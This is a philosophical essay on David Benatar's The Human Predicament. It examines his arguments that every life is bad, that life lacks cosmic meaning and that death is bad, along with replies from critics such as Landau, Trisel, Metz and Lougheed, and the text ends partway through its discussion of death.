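# David Benatar's The Human Predicament: meaning, death and pessimism

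## The book and its case that every human life is bad

*The Human Predicament: A Candid Guide to Life's Biggest Questions* is a work of philosophical pessimism by David Benatar, a South African philosopher who made his career at the University of Cape Town. Oxford University Press published it in 2017. Benatar argues that human life is bad and that death is bad too, so dying does not generally solve the problem of living. When Peter Ohlin, a philosophy editor at the press, asked him to summarize the predicament, Benatar answered that people struggle, often without success, to avoid unpleasantness, and that the struggle serves no ultimate purpose. Death can relieve the suffering, but it is annihilation, which he counts as a further misfortune.

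*The Human Predicament* (2017) begins with meaning. Benatar grants that a life can matter to a family or a community but denies that any life matters on the scale of the universe. The chapters that follow cover the quality of life, death, immortality and suicide. The abstract on the University of Cape Town's page for the book describes its outlook as a "substantial, but not unmitigated, pessimism". Benatar thinks people should take what joy and meaning they can decently get, but he argues in the chapter on quality that some lives are worse than others and none is good.

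### What the book inherits

Benatar had already defended antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to bring new people into existence, in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). The book's best-known argument rests on what he calls the basic asymmetry, that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys that absence, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. Never existing therefore has the advantage of avoiding pain, and the missed pleasure is not a disadvantage. Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm.

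The asymmetry does not settle how great a harm it is to come into existence. Even a life of bliss with one pinprick in it would count as a harm. In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), a long reply to his critics, Benatar left the size of the harm to a separate argument about the quality of life, and added that this argument can also stand alone. This matters for reading the later book because the many philosophers who reject the asymmetry still have to answer the quality-of-life argument.

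"Quality of life" here means how good or bad a life is for the person living it, which may differ from how good it seems to that person. Benatar thinks that people who ask whether a life is worth living conflate two questions, whether it is worth starting and whether it is worth continuing. A life is worth starting if it is good enough to justify creating the person who will live it, and worth continuing if going on with it is in the interest of the person already living it. He gives the example of a film that is bad enough that a viewer who had known in advance would have stayed at home, but not bad enough that the viewer should walk out. (In a podcast conversation covered by Big Think's *Is living really better than never being born at all?* (2017), the example is a disappointing play.) Benatar holds that no life is worth starting but some lives are worth continuing. Matej Sušnik (2020),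 in *Why would very bad lives be worth continuing?*, challenges him to explain how very bad lives could be worth continuing.

### Adding up a life

Benatar set out the whole argument for general readers in *No life is good*, an essay from Philosophy Press, and the book's fourth chapter argues along much the same lines. He starts with everyday discomforts. People spend a surprising share of their time hungry, thirsty, tired, too hot, too cold or in need of a toilet. They itch, catch colds and stand in queues. They also feel bored, anxious, irritated and lonely. Benatar grants that each of these is minor, but he thinks people ignore them entirely when they judge how good their lives are.

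People also risk serious harms such as severe burns, paralysis, cancer and serious depression. Most people escape most of them, but the chances accumulate over eighty years. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Ethics in Focus with David Benatar and David Wasserman*, a joint interview with the bioethicist Wasserman, Benatar called the lifetime chance of something terrible "really immense". Even people who avoid disaster spend only a short time in their prime and then decline for a long time.

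Brooke Alan Trisel (2012), in *How Best to Prevent Future Persons From Suffering*, thought this picture was one-sided. He pointed out that about 94% of children are born without a serious birth defect, and that 78% of primary-care patients in a World Health Organization study had no persistent pain in the previous year. Benatar answered that birth defects are only a few of the thousands of possible calamities, and that the pain figure covers one year. The share of people who suffer persistent pain at some point in their lives must be higher than 22%, but how much higher is hard to say, since the same people often have pain year after year. A high risk of calamity is a reason to hesitate before creating someone, but Benatar claims that every life is bad, and the risk does not show that the lives of people who escape calamity are bad.

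To show that even lucky people's lives are bad, Benatar points to imbalances between good and bad. He argues that the worst pains are worse than the best pleasures are good, and asks whether anyone would accept an hour of the worst pain in return for an hour of the most sublime pleasure. In an interview with Farsight, *The case for anti natalism*, he raised the offer to twenty-three hours of pleasure and said that most people would still refuse. Intense pleasures also pass quickly, while pain can last for years, and he says that chronic pain is common but there is no such thing as chronic pleasure. Finally, a person can lose an eye or a lifetime's learning in an instant, but no event confers sight or learning nearly as fast.

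The claim about chronic pleasure is the weakest of these. A reader who lives with chronic pain asked, in a comment under the Philosophy Press essay, whether Benatar had ever been in love. The other claims seem broadly right. But they establish something like an exchange rate between pain and pleasure, and the balance of a life also depends on how much of each it contains. Iddo Landau's *Benatar on the Badness of All Human Lives* (2021) made this point with an imaginary woman, Anna, who has many powerful pleasures and a few brief, weak pains. Suppose each unit of pain cancels three units of pleasure. A life with a hundred units of pleasure and ten of pain still finishes seventy ahead. Anna would refuse the hour of agony like everyone else, but we can't infer anything about the balance of her life from that, because her life contains no such hour.

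Landau calls people like Anna "good lifers". They are sometimes sad or ill, but they have close relationships, work they mostly enjoy, decent health, and enough money. They also have a pleasant background feeling even before any particular pleasure arrives, which looks much like chronic pleasure. Since Benatar claims that every human life is bad, a single good lifer refutes his claim.

### Three theories of wellbeing

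Benatar argues that human life goes badly on all three of the theories philosophers usually distinguish about what makes a life go well, so his case does not depend on choosing among them. According to hedonism, only pleasure and pain count. According to desire-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. According to objective-list theories, things such as knowledge, virtue and the appreciation of beauty are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

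The discomforts and imbalances make up the hedonist case. On desires, Benatar observes that many are never satisfied, most of the others take time and effort to satisfy, and satisfaction is brief, as when people eat and are hungry again a few hours later. On his account, people therefore spend far more of their lives wanting things than having what they want.

Landau doubts that frustrated desires outnumber satisfied ones. People constantly satisfy desires they barely notice, such as the desire to talk to a friend or to think about something, and he cites the philosopher Jason Marsh's suggestion that these alone might outnumber the frustrations. His better objection is that desires shouldn't simply be counted, because some matter more than others. Thomas Edison reportedly failed more than nine thousand times before he made a working battery, but nobody would call the project a catastrophe,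 because the battery was what he mainly wanted. Benatar could reply that important desires go unsatisfied too. That is true of many lives, but his argument requires it to be true of every life.

For the objective goods, Benatar measures how far human beings fall short instead of weighing good against bad. Everyone knows only a tiny fraction of what there is to know, so the most learned person alive is much closer to total ignorance than to omniscience. Human senses pick up only a narrow band of colours, sounds and smells, which limits appreciation of beauty. The morally best people could be a great deal better. He also thinks a lifespan of eighty years, many of them frail, is terrible compared with several thousand years of youthful vigour.

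To support this argument, Benatar has to explain why people who think their own lives are good are mistaken, and to justify measuring human lives against things no human could have.

### Why he distrusts favourable reports

Most people tell researchers that they are happy. Benatar discounts this evidence because of three findings from psychology. The first is a bias towards optimism. People recall good experiences more readily than bad ones, expect their futures to go better than they will, and mostly rate their own lives as above average. The second is adaptation. People's assessments of their lives drop after a misfortune, then climb back towards the old level even though the misfortune remains. Benatar's example is someone who loses the use of their legs and in time reports much the same wellbeing as before. The third is comparison. People judge their lives against other people's, so their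 assessments leave out evils that afflict everyone, such as ageing.

Trisel objected that the research on optimism relies heavily on American undergraduates, and that Japanese students in some studies showed no optimistic bias or even a pessimistic one. Benatar replied that those studies tested only predictions about the future, which are one symptom of the bias among several, and that research on how people remember good and bad experiences had also covered children and mill-workers, with almost no exceptions to the bias. Benatar probably has the better argument about whether the bias exists, but what matters is its size, which neither of them establishes.

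Adaptation is the finding readers are most likely to know, usually through the claim that lottery winners end up no happier than people with paralysed limbs. That claim comes from a 1978 study by the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 people who had won large prizes in the Illinois state lottery, 22 people from the same areas who had not, and 29 people who had become paraplegic or quadriplegic in accidents, most of them within the past year. Everyone rated their present happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00 and the comparison group 3.82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The accident victims averaged 2.96.

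The accident victims' score is above the middle of the scale and higher than many people would have guessed, but it is clearly lower than everyone else's. The popular version of the result is therefore wrong about them. The study also could not have shown anyone returning to an earlier level, because the researchers spoke to each person once and had no measurement from before the accident or the win.

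Later researchers had better data. For a 2007 paper, Richard Lucas used two long-running national surveys, one German and one British, that question the same people every year. He could therefore compare how satisfied people were with their lives after they became disabled with what they had said years earlier. He followed 679 people in the German survey and 272 in the British one. Their satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, with larger falls among the more severely disabled, and recovered very little over the following years.

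Benatar knows that adaptation is often incomplete. He argues in the book that everyone accepts there is some adaptation, that it is sometimes significant, and that this is enough to make self-assessments unreliable. Landau thinks Benatar draws this conclusion too quickly, and he seems right. A bathroom scale that reads a little low can still show whether its owner has gained weight. If disability lowers reported satisfaction and keeps it low, then the reports reflect something about how people's lives are going.

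However, a reply Benatar made to Saul Smilansky also applies to the panel studies. Smilansky had argued that people report more happiness in countries where conditions are better, as one would expect if the reports were accurate. Benatar answered that the pattern is equally compatible with a global illusion. If everyone overrates their life by the same amount, people in good conditions will still report more happiness than people in bad ones, and a newly disabled person's score will still fall, but every score will be too high. Lucas's data measure changes and differences in reported happiness, so they cannot settle whether its overall level is accurate, which is what Benatar disputes.

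This reply protects Benatar's position, but if no pattern in people's reports can show that their assessments are roughly right, adaptation and comparison cannot show that they are wildly wrong either. Landau quotes Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown, psychologists on whose work Benatar relies, describing such illusions as typically mild. If the bias is mild, a life reported as "very good" would still be good. Researchers can measure the bias where there is an independent check, such as how many drivers actually have accidents. There is no such check on how good a life is overall, so the claims that the distortion is mild and that it is severe both go beyond what anyone has measured.

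Adaptation may not be a distortion at all. Christine Vitrano (2021) argues in a reply to the book that people's resilience in adversity is something to celebrate, not regret. Someone who can no longer walk, for example, finds new work, relies on different friends, stops wanting to run and starts to enjoy things they used to ignore. When that person reports feeling better, the simplest explanation is that their life has become better. Benatar treats the report as an error because the person still cannot walk, but that assumes walking matters as much in the new life as it did in the old one. On a hedonist view that assumption is plainly wrong, because renewed enjoyment is itself an improvement.

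Benatar concedes that thinking one's life is good can make it somewhat better, and that there may be a feedback loop between the two. He insists only that the life will not become as good as the person believes. That seems right in some cases. A person who has learned to live with an abusive partner may report being content, and few of us would take the report at face value. The claim is less convincing for someone who has come to use a wheelchair and built a different life around it.

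### Bad by what standard?

As Benatar says, proving that people overrate their lives would not prove that their lives are bad. Their lives might be good, but less good than they think. His case therefore depends on the discomforts, frustrations and shortfalls he lists, and on the standard he uses to judge them.

Benatar often judges human life by imagining how luckier beings would see it. In the book, he suggests that a species that never felt hunger or fatigue would rightly take those discomforts more seriously than humans do. Landau (2019), in *Two Arguments for the Badness and Meaninglessness of Life*, objects that nobody knows what such beings would think. Rich people do not generally regard the middle class as poor, and very clever people do not regard everyone else as stupid. Even if the lucky species did look down on human life, Landau sees no reason to adopt its opinion over that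 of a less fortunate species that would find human life splendid.

In his later paper, he discusses measuring distance from the ideal. Warren Buffett owns a minute fraction of the world's wealth, so he is much closer to owning nothing than to owning everything, but it would be absurd to conclude that he is poor. Similarly, a person may know almost none of what there is to know and still know enough to understand their work, their friends and a fair amount of history. Measuring distance from the ideal ignores the fact that the first portion of a good thing is often worth far more than the hundredth.

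Benatar begins his defence by imagining a species, *Homo infortunatus*, whose members are nearly always hungry and die at about thirty. Suppose a pessimist among them complains, and an optimist replies that with longer lives and fuller stomachs they would no longer be *infortunati*. The reply may be true, but it is no comfort. Benatar asks how good a creature's life is, and he accuses his critics of answering a different question, how good a life that kind of creature can have.

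This works against anyone who thinks that human limits should be exempt from criticism. Wasserman comes close to that view when he says that a conception of human flourishing must take into account at least some human limitations, including mortality. But Landau gives a different reason why the lives of the *infortunati* are bad. Their constant hunger is torture and leaves them too weak to do much that is worth doing, unlike the mild hunger people feel before lunch. We can see that their lives are bad without comparing them with a better-fed species, and it would be just as true if we were starving too.

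Benatar also denies that his standard is alien to human values. He says people already value health, understanding, vigour and long life, and the wider perspective only lets them see how little of these they get, which they otherwise miss because their imagination is limited. He answers the charge that perfection is an arbitrary standard by arguing that any lower one would be more arbitrary. An examiner, he says, can mark out of a hundred and still set one threshold for a pass and another for a first. Similarly, one can judge all lives against perfection and still say that a life far short of it is worth continuing.

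The analogy is a good one, and it helps his critics at least as much as it helps him. An essay that scores 65 is 35 marks short of perfect, but it is not a bad essay. The mark shows only how far the essay falls short, and the examiner needs some other reason for deciding where failure begins. Benatar suggests that one might set the threshold for starting a life at perfection, in the sense that only a perfect life would be no harm at all. That is a possible view about when creating someone harms them, but it leaves open whether an imperfect life is bad for the person who has it.

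Benatar's exchange with Trisel about pain reflects the same disagreement. Trisel points to people who cannot feel pain because of a rare congenital condition. They burn themselves, bite through their tongues and often die in childhood, so the capacity for pain is useful. Benatar replies that useful pain still hurts, that the agony of kidney stones was no use to anyone for most of history, and that needing pain to stay alive is a dreadful feature of life. Trisel is asking what would be better for creatures subject to the laws of nature, while Benatar is asking what would be better without that constraint. Each is right about his own question, but only Trisel's concerns whether a person would be better off without pain as things are.

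If comparing a life with perfection cannot show that it is bad, Benatar has to weigh its goods against its evils, and someone has to decide how much a friendship counts against a month of toothache. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on Benatar's work, Hallich and Hauskeller (2022) report two philosophers who would leave that judgement to the person living the life. Christine Overall holds that people are the authorities on their own lives. Michael Hauskeller goes further and denies any difference between feeling that one's life is worth living and its being so. Hauskeller's claim is too strong, since people can be wrong about their marriages and their health, and presumably about whether their lives are worth living.

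Benatar's alternative is to discount such judgments heavily, but his own argument depends on them. To prove that the worst pains outweigh the best pleasures, he points out that people refuse to accept those pains in exchange for those pleasures. He could say that these refusals deserve more trust because they go against people's usual optimism. That is a fair point, but it only gives him a reason to correct people's judgments downwards. To conclude that every life is bad, he needs a correction large enough to overturn the judgment of the most fortunate and clear-sighted person who ever lived, and the psychology he cites does not support one anywhere near that large.

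## Whether it matters that life has no cosmic meaning

Benatar thinks that even someone who enjoys her life, and is right about how well it is going, lacks something important, because her life has no significance or purpose from the standpoint of the whole universe. He calls such significance or purpose cosmic meaning and holds that no human life has it. Many lives do have terrestrial meaning, which is significance from a human standpoint, such as mattering to a family, a community or humanity. He accepts the label "nihilistic" for his view of cosmic meaning but rejects it for his view of meaning in general.

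Benatar thinks people who ask about the meaning of life are asking whether it is important or has a purpose. In his view, a life gains meaning by reaching beyond the person's own limits, either by making a significant difference to others or by serving some purpose larger than oneself. Whether it does so doesn't depend on what the person believes, so someone who thinks her life has been pointless can be wrong. Benatar gave Ohlin the example of someone who finds it meaningful to pray to a deity. If the deity does not exist, the prayers reach nobody, and praying may not be meaningful however strongly the person feels that it is.

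### One life from four standpoints

Benatar thinks that how much meaning a life has depends on the standpoint from which it is judged. A woman who teaches mathematics in a small town for thirty-five years might talk a pupil out of leaving school at fifteen and teach him in the evenings until he passes his exams. Her life matters a great deal to him. It also matters to her family, and to the town, where half the adults learned algebra from her. Benatar accepts all this. In an excerpt from the book on the quotation site Quotewise, he lists teaching the young, caring for the sick and advancing knowledge among the ways of making a positive mark.

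Her life has hardly any meaning from the standpoint of humanity. Trisel (2019) notes in *How Human Life Matters in the Universe* that Benatar's examples of people whose lives do have meaning at this level are Albert Einstein, Alan Turing and the Buddha. Meaning is generally harder to attain from wider standpoints, although Benatar allows exceptions, such as a person whose family and community have shunned her but who makes a difference to the wider world.

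Even Einstein's life has no meaning from the standpoint of the universe, because nothing beyond Earth would be different if he or the teacher had never lived. Benatar thinks the same is true of the whole species. Human effects are also short-lived. Benatar describes someone walking through an old graveyard, reading the names of the dead and of the relatives who mourned them, and realizing that the mourners are long dead too.

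Benatar claims both that people serve no purpose in the cosmos and that they have no effect on it beyond Earth. Either claim could be true without the other. A collision between galaxies has vast effects but no purpose. Someone who believes God wants her to look after a sick neighbour sees this very small act as serving a cosmic purpose.

### God, genes and an empty universe

The most familiar way to restore cosmic meaning is to say that God gives people a purpose. *Let's Read* (2021), a blogger's long summary of the book with many extracts, includes the objections that Benatar collects from other writers. One is that serving God's purposes would make people puppets. Another is that some purposes would be no comfort, such as being created as food for passing intergalactic travellers.

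These objections leave room for a better purpose. Benatar agrees that it would be wonderful if a loving God had created people for a good reason, but his main reply is that there is plenty of evidence against this. In a passage quoted on Quotewise, he imagines a visitor to North Korea whose minder explains away every sign of hunger and fear as consistent with the perfect goodness of the Great Leader. Benatar calls these explanations "Kimdicy", after theodicy, the attempt to reconcile God's goodness with evil. His reply is a version of the argument from evil, so a believer who thinks that argument can be answered has no reason yet to accept that life lacks cosmic meaning.

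Other people look to biology and say that the purpose of life is to make more life. Benatar replies that evolution is not an agent and has no purposes. He adds that people don't think having a great many children makes a life especially meaningful. This seems right, and few philosophers would dispute it.

In *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2014), Guy Kahane argues that human beings have value and that, if there is no other life in the universe, nothing else does. We would then have more value than anything else in existence. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Secular Frontier's *Kahane on Cosmic Insignificance*, we might therefore be of immense cosmic significance, though we can't yet tell. Benatar answers that being alone would make us unique, which is not the same as being significant.

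That answer is a little hasty, because Kahane's argument depends on value as well as rarity. If a fire destroys every painting in a museum except one, the remaining painting is the most valuable thing in the building, and anyone who cares about art should look at it first. But it has not gained a purpose or done anything for the building. Similarly, Kahane gives a reason why an impartial observer of the universe should pay attention to us, but he does not show that we have the purpose or effect Benatar was looking for.

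### Settling for Earth

The philosopher Thomas Nagel pointed out that justifications come to an end within a life. Nobody needs a larger purpose to take an aspirin for a headache or stop a child from touching a hot stove. Perhaps, then, people should stop judging their lives from the cosmic standpoint. Benatar accepts Nagel's point, but he thinks people can still ask what life as a whole is for. He compares life to backgammon. A player can justify each move by the rules and aims of the game and still wonder what the point of the game is, and whether to teach it to the children.

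The comparison shows that it makes sense to ask about the point of a whole life, but not that the answer has to come from the cosmos. People who ask themselves why they play backgammon usually answer that it is fun, or that they like the company. Those reasons lie outside the game but still within ordinary human life.

Benatar has another reply to people who say that terrestrial meaning is enough. He argues that however much individuals matter to one another, this gives no point to the existence of the species, and each person remains a cog in a pointless enterprise. He also suspects his opponents of sour grapes. He thinks that, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, they persuade themselves that the cosmic meaning they cannot have was never worth wanting. This may well be true of some of them, but it is a charge about motives, and it succeeds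 only if cosmic meaning would be worth having.

Benatar thinks it matters that life has no cosmic meaning because such meaning would be good "for extensions of the same reasons" that make other kinds of meaning good. People want to matter. Life is full of struggle and suffering and then ends in death, so it is reasonable to want it all to be for something. He adds that even those who think this yearning is misguided should see the tragedy of creatures who suffer such anxiety over their insignificance. That is true, but it applies only to people who feel the anxiety, not to those who never think about the matter.

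The ordinary reasons for wanting to matter probably do not extend as far as Benatar's argument requires. A teacher matters to her pupil because she made his life better. Wanting to help people in one's own town leads naturally to wanting to help people in the next town, or everywhere, because somebody benefits at each step. But as far as anyone knows, there is nobody beyond Earth to benefit.

### Impact on dead matter

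Landau presses this point in his 2019 paper. If the rest of the cosmos is dead matter, he can't see why affecting it would add meaning to anyone's life. People don't mind having no effect on a neighbour who is washing the dishes, and those who think a meaningful life must include love don't require anyone to love everybody. He then imagines that everything outside the solar system vanishes. We would affect a far larger share of what exists, but it would be odd to say that our lives had become more meaningful.

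Benatar could reply that he cares about purpose, which shrinking the universe would not give us. This is probably his best answer, but if the size of the universe is irrelevant, it can't be part of our misfortune that we are, in his words, "insignificant specks in a vast universe". A species on the only planet in existence would be just as badly off. Landau also complains that Benatar never explains how affecting distant stars would give life a point, or why love, knowledge and beauty fail to.

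Vitrano agrees that the lack of cosmic meaning is no serious reason for regret, and argues that Benatar undervalues terrestrial meaning, especially as judged from the narrower standpoints. Some of what Benatar says supports her. He thinks no human life has ever had cosmic meaning, yet most people have coped without it. But he writes that without terrestrial meaning our lives would be "miserable and unbearable" and it would be hard to get up each day.

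Trisel thinks that human life does have some cosmic meaning. He concedes that nobody created us for a purpose and that we control very little beyond Earth, but he argues that achievements are valuable in themselves, so each one adds value to the universe. Following the philosopher Gwen Bradford, he holds that an achievement is worth more when it takes more effort and thought and when its product is more valuable, so developing the theory of relativity is worth far more than washing a car. He also thinks that as individual lives gain meaning, humanity as a whole does too.

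Trisel also argues that if meaning comes from transcending limits, as Benatar's own definition has it, Benatar should have asked whether humanity has transcended any. Modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, yet by 2010 the Hubble Space Telescope had let them see galaxies as they were more than 13 billion years ago, 480 million years after the Big Bang. A referee objected that knowing about the cosmos is not the same as mattering to it. Trisel replied that knowledge alone would not be enough, since we would gain no meaning from the laws of motion if aliens had worked them out and passed them on to us. He argued that the discoveries count because people made them, with great difficulty, and because the results were valuable.

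The referee's objection survives this reply. Trisel explains why the discoveries are admirable, but seeing a distant galaxy does nothing for the galaxy. If value on Earth counts as cosmic simply because Earth is in the universe, then the teacher adds some as well, and much of the dispute with Benatar becomes verbal. (Trisel would say that she adds too little to make her whole life cosmically meaningful, and that Einstein added enough.)

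He is right, though, to ask Benatar what we would do with more control over the rest of the universe, and why having it would make our lives matter more. Without an answer, it is hard to say exactly what people are missing. In *Why the indifference of the universe is irrelevant to life's meaning*, he adds that our lives would probably be no better even if the universe cared about us.

### Regretting what nobody could have had

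In *Does the lack of cosmic meaning make our lives bad?*, Metz (2022) accepts for the sake of argument that no human life has cosmic meaning, but denies that this gives us much to regret. He first doubts that cosmic meaning would be more important than the meaning available on Earth. Making contact with aliens would be meaningful, but few people would give up their spouse or children for the chance, and voters would condemn a government that spent most of its budget on the search.

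Lougheed (2023), in *Benatar and Metz on Cosmic Meaning and Anti-natalism*, defends Benatar by replying that the United States spends about $22 billion a year on NASA while hundreds of millions of people go hungry, and that astronauts leave their families for months and sometimes die. But by his own figure NASA gets only about half of one per cent of government spending, and a country that ranked cosmic meaning above terrestrial meaning would probably spend more. Lougheed eventually concedes that neither he nor Metz can know what meeting aliens would be worth.

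Metz's second argument allows that cosmic meaning might be the greater good. He claims that the more remote the possibility of having some benefit, the less reasonable it is to feel sad or disappointed about not having it. He illustrates this with a series of people who fail to win a lottery:

- The first buys the winning ticket, forgets it in a pocket and destroys it in the wash.
- The second would have won by going to the shop next door, which she often visits.
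- The third would have had to drive for an hour to a shop she had never visited.
- The fourth could only have bought a ticket for a draw that had already taken place.
- The fifth lives in a world where nobody has ever set up a lottery.

The first person in the series has every reason to be upset, and the fifth has none. Metz puts cosmic meaning at the far end. We could not have had it, so its absence is not the sort of drawback that should make us regret our lives or refrain from creating new ones.

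Lougheed has the same reactions to the lottery cases but thinks death is a counterexample to the principle behind them. Metz and Benatar both assume there is no God or afterlife. On that assumption, a world in which people never die is extremely remote, yet it seems perfectly reasonable to be sad that one must die.

A defender of Metz could argue, with the philosopher Bernard Williams, that living forever would be boring, so there is nothing to regret. Lougheed points out that Metz himself rejects this argument, because he holds that a boring life can still be meaningful. Mother Teresa's life, for example, would have been significant even if her work had bored her. Lougheed is more worried about repetition, since someone who could remember only a hundred languages at a time would eventually start relearning the ones she had forgotten. But his counterexample doesn't require immortality, because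 a life of 100,000 years is also wildly out of reach. He thinks inquiry would take an extremely long time to become dull, because humans have barely begun it, and that it is reasonable to regret not getting that time.

The example of death damages only part of Metz's position. Much of what we feel about death fits his principle that regret is less reasonable the more remote the good we lack. People usually find it sadder when someone dies at thirty than at ninety-five, and one natural explanation is that the person who died at thirty came much closer to having more years. Lougheed casts doubt on the step from "less reasonable" to "not reasonable at all", which Metz needs to conclude that the lack of cosmic meaning is no loss to us. Metz can partly resist this objection, since much of the sadness about death concerns things that are not remote, such as another ten years or seeing a grandchild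 grow up, and it is less clear that many people mourn the loss of their next 100,000 years.

The lottery cases also have a flaw that Lougheed does not mention. The woman who washed her ticket is upset partly because of her own carelessness, but how upset she should be is a separate question from how bad it is to lack the money. If two people are blind from birth, and one narrowly missed a treatment while the other lived centuries before it was invented, the first has more reason to be bitter, but blindness is just as bad for the second. So the remoteness of cosmic meaning does not by itself show that lacking it isn't bad.

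### Pessimism without the cosmos

In *Ultimate Meaning*, Weinberg (2021) is as gloomy as Benatar about the point of life, but her argument does not depend on our place in the universe. She says the point of an activity is a valued end that always lies outside the activity. A builder puts up a hut for shelter, and a parent stacks blocks with a child out of love for the child. She thinks people also put effort into the larger project of leading their lives as a whole. Since that project includes everything they aim at, nothing remains outside it to be its point. She concludes that leading a life has no point, even though most of what we do in our lives does.

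Weinberg insists that this is a different problem from Benatar's. Benatar is open to the idea that a good God could give us cosmic meaning, but Weinberg thinks no God could solve her problem. An afterlife would just make life longer, and people in heaven could still ask what the rest of it was for. Influence over distant galaxies would not help either.

Turp, Hollinshead and Rowe (2022), in *Don't Worry, Be Happy*, object that the point of a life can lie outside it even though the person pursues it from within. A campaigner's marches and speeches are part of her life, but the justice that later generations enjoy is not. Weinberg (2022), in *Replies to Critics*, answers that justice is one of the values the campaigner pursues in leading her life, so it falls inside that project. Her critics seem to have the better argument. A builder works with shelter in mind, but that does not make the shelter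 part of the building work. Similarly, the point of a teacher's life could be the good of pupils who will outlive her. Weinberg would ask what the teacher should do if she achieved her aim and still had years to live. That is a real question about what to do next, but her life can have had a point even if she needs to find another.

Weinberg is more persuasive when she says that a fact can be sad even if nobody could have changed it. Her example is a man of ninety-nine who is sad that he is too old to run a fast marathon, and it would be silly to call him confused. His sadness is easy to understand because he has lost an ability that younger men have. But nobody has lost cosmic meaning, and if Benatar is right, nobody has it. Tartaglia, in *Neutral Nihilism*, argues that the lack of a cosmic goal is neither good nor bad, and seems bad only to people who previously held false beliefs about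 meaning.

The disagreement is about whether missing an unattainable good makes a life worse, or only less good than one can imagine. Benatar's basic asymmetry says that an absent pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. We usually say that something deprives a person of a good if she would otherwise have had it, and by that test nothing deprives us of cosmic meaning. Benatar could reject the test by pointing to people born incurably blind, whose lives are surely harder for it. But nobody thinks a child unfortunate because she has no wings, although it would be marvellous to fly. Sight helps people do many things they already have reason to do, whereas it is hard to name anything that cosmic meaning would help the teacher do.

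In a note to the book, Benatar leaves open whether reason requires us to regret our cosmic insignificance or merely permits it. Landau replies, rightly, that permission is too weak for a book about a predicament that all human beings share. A person who longs to matter to the universe and cannot is disappointed, and that disappointment makes her life worse. But Benatar still has to explain how lacking cosmic significance worsens the life of someone who has never wanted it, and it is not enough that having it might be good.

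## Why death is bad, and whether immortality would be better

Benatar thinks death is normally a further misfortune, not a way out of the human predicament. He uses "death" to mean the end of a person's existence, not the process of dying, which everyone agrees can be painful. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is not bad for the person who dies, because the dead do not exist to suffer it.

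### Epicurus and the gunman

Epicurus argued that only pleasure and pain can be good or bad for people, and that the dead feel neither. He also argued that death has not come while we exist, and that once it has come we no longer exist, so there is never anybody for it to be bad for. He meant these arguments as therapy, to cure people of a fear that spoils their lives, as Rebello (2019) explains in *Living in the Shadow of Death*, a thesis that Benatar supervised.

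Benatar answers the argument from experience with an example, reproduced in *Let's Read*, of a husband who hides an affair so well that his wife never finds out, and who takes care that she catches no disease. Many people think the affair is still bad for her. If they are right, something can be bad for a person without making her feel bad. A convinced hedonist will deny that the affair harms her, but Wareham's reply in *Deprivation and the See-saw of Death* works even against hedonists. A vaccination is good for a child because it prevents a painful disease, even though she never feels the disease. Death can likewise be bad because it prevents pleasures.

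Neither reply explains when death is bad for the person who dies, since the wife and the child are both alive. Rebello thinks death may be bad for people after it happens, or timelessly. The puzzle is probably less serious than it looks. If a woman dies at thirty and would otherwise have lived happily to ninety, her life went less well than it would have, and it is hard to see why that fact must hold at a particular time.

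Benatar also asks what it would be like to believe Epicurus. He imagines a terrorist who ties up an Epicurean, forces a gun into his mouth and keeps threatening to fire. If the Epicurean stays calm, he must think it makes no difference to him whether the man pulls the trigger. If he is terrified, he must think surviving would be bad for him, because he would live with the trauma. But he can't think being shot would be good for him either, because on his view death can be neither good nor bad for him.

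Wareham infers from the Epicurean view that killing never directly harms the victim. An Epicurean can still condemn murder, which Rebello suggests may be wrong because it treats a person as a mere means or shows a vicious character. But an Epicurean cannot give the reason most people would give first, that murder harms the victim. Rebello also argues that if death never leaves anyone better or worse off, nobody has a self-interested reason to prolong their life or to end it. A patient with a painless but fatal illness would have no such reason to take the cure. Few people could accept that, and it seems the best argument against the Epicurean view.

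### What a death costs

Most philosophers who think death can be bad accept the deprivation account, on which death is bad for the person who dies to the extent that it takes away a future that would have been good. Timmerman (2021), in *Annihilation Isn't Bad For You*, uses a formula from the philosopher Ben Bradley:

*value of an event for a person = value for her of the actual course of events − value for her of the nearest course of events without it*

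"Nearest" means most similar to what actually happened. In one of Timmerman's examples, a woman dies in a car crash at thirty and would otherwise have had sixty more happy years, worth 600 units of good. If her first thirty years were worth 300, her life without the crash would have been worth 900, so the value of her death is 300 minus 900, or −600. A man who dies at 105 and would have had two more happy years, worth 20 units, loses only 20. The years already lived cancel out because they are part of both lives being compared. Since the formula compares one life with another, it doesn't require putting a value on being dead, which an Epicurean would refuse to do.

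Death can also be good for someone overall, as it is for a man in the last stages of a paralysing disease who has only agony ahead of him.

Now suppose two assassins are trying to kill the same man. The first assassin's bullet kills him, but if it had missed, the second assassin's would have killed him a second later. Even if his life was as good as the young woman's would have been, at ten units a year, he loses well under a millionth of a unit. The formula therefore implies that his murder was hardly bad for him.

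### Why Benatar adds annihilation

Benatar accepts the deprivation account but thinks it is incomplete. On his annihilation account, death is also bad because it destroys the person, no matter how much future they lose. He thinks people have an interest in "continued existence itself" as well as in the good things it would bring. On this view, death was bad for the murdered man even though he had almost no future to lose.

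Benatar thinks death may be the lesser of two evils for people who are dying in misery, but that it is still bad for them. As evidence he points to the way people mourn. If a patient has nothing good left to lose, then on the deprivation account alone the worst is over before she dies. Her family should grieve most when her illness becomes hopeless and be relieved when she dies. In fact they mourn her death, and Benatar thinks they are mourning her annihilation. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because families also cry at the funerals of people who had advanced dementia. Benatar holds that advanced dementia can annihilate a person before her body dies, and that her later death is then not bad at all.

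Another of his reasons concerns age. If a newborn and a twenty-year-old would each have lived to eighty, the newborn loses eighty years and the twenty-year-old sixty, yet many people think the twenty-year-old's death is worse. Benatar explains this by saying that a newborn has little interest in continuing to exist, and that this interest grows as it becomes a person. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, reports that Benatar thinks death is worst in a person's prime and gradually less bad afterwards, because there is less to lose.

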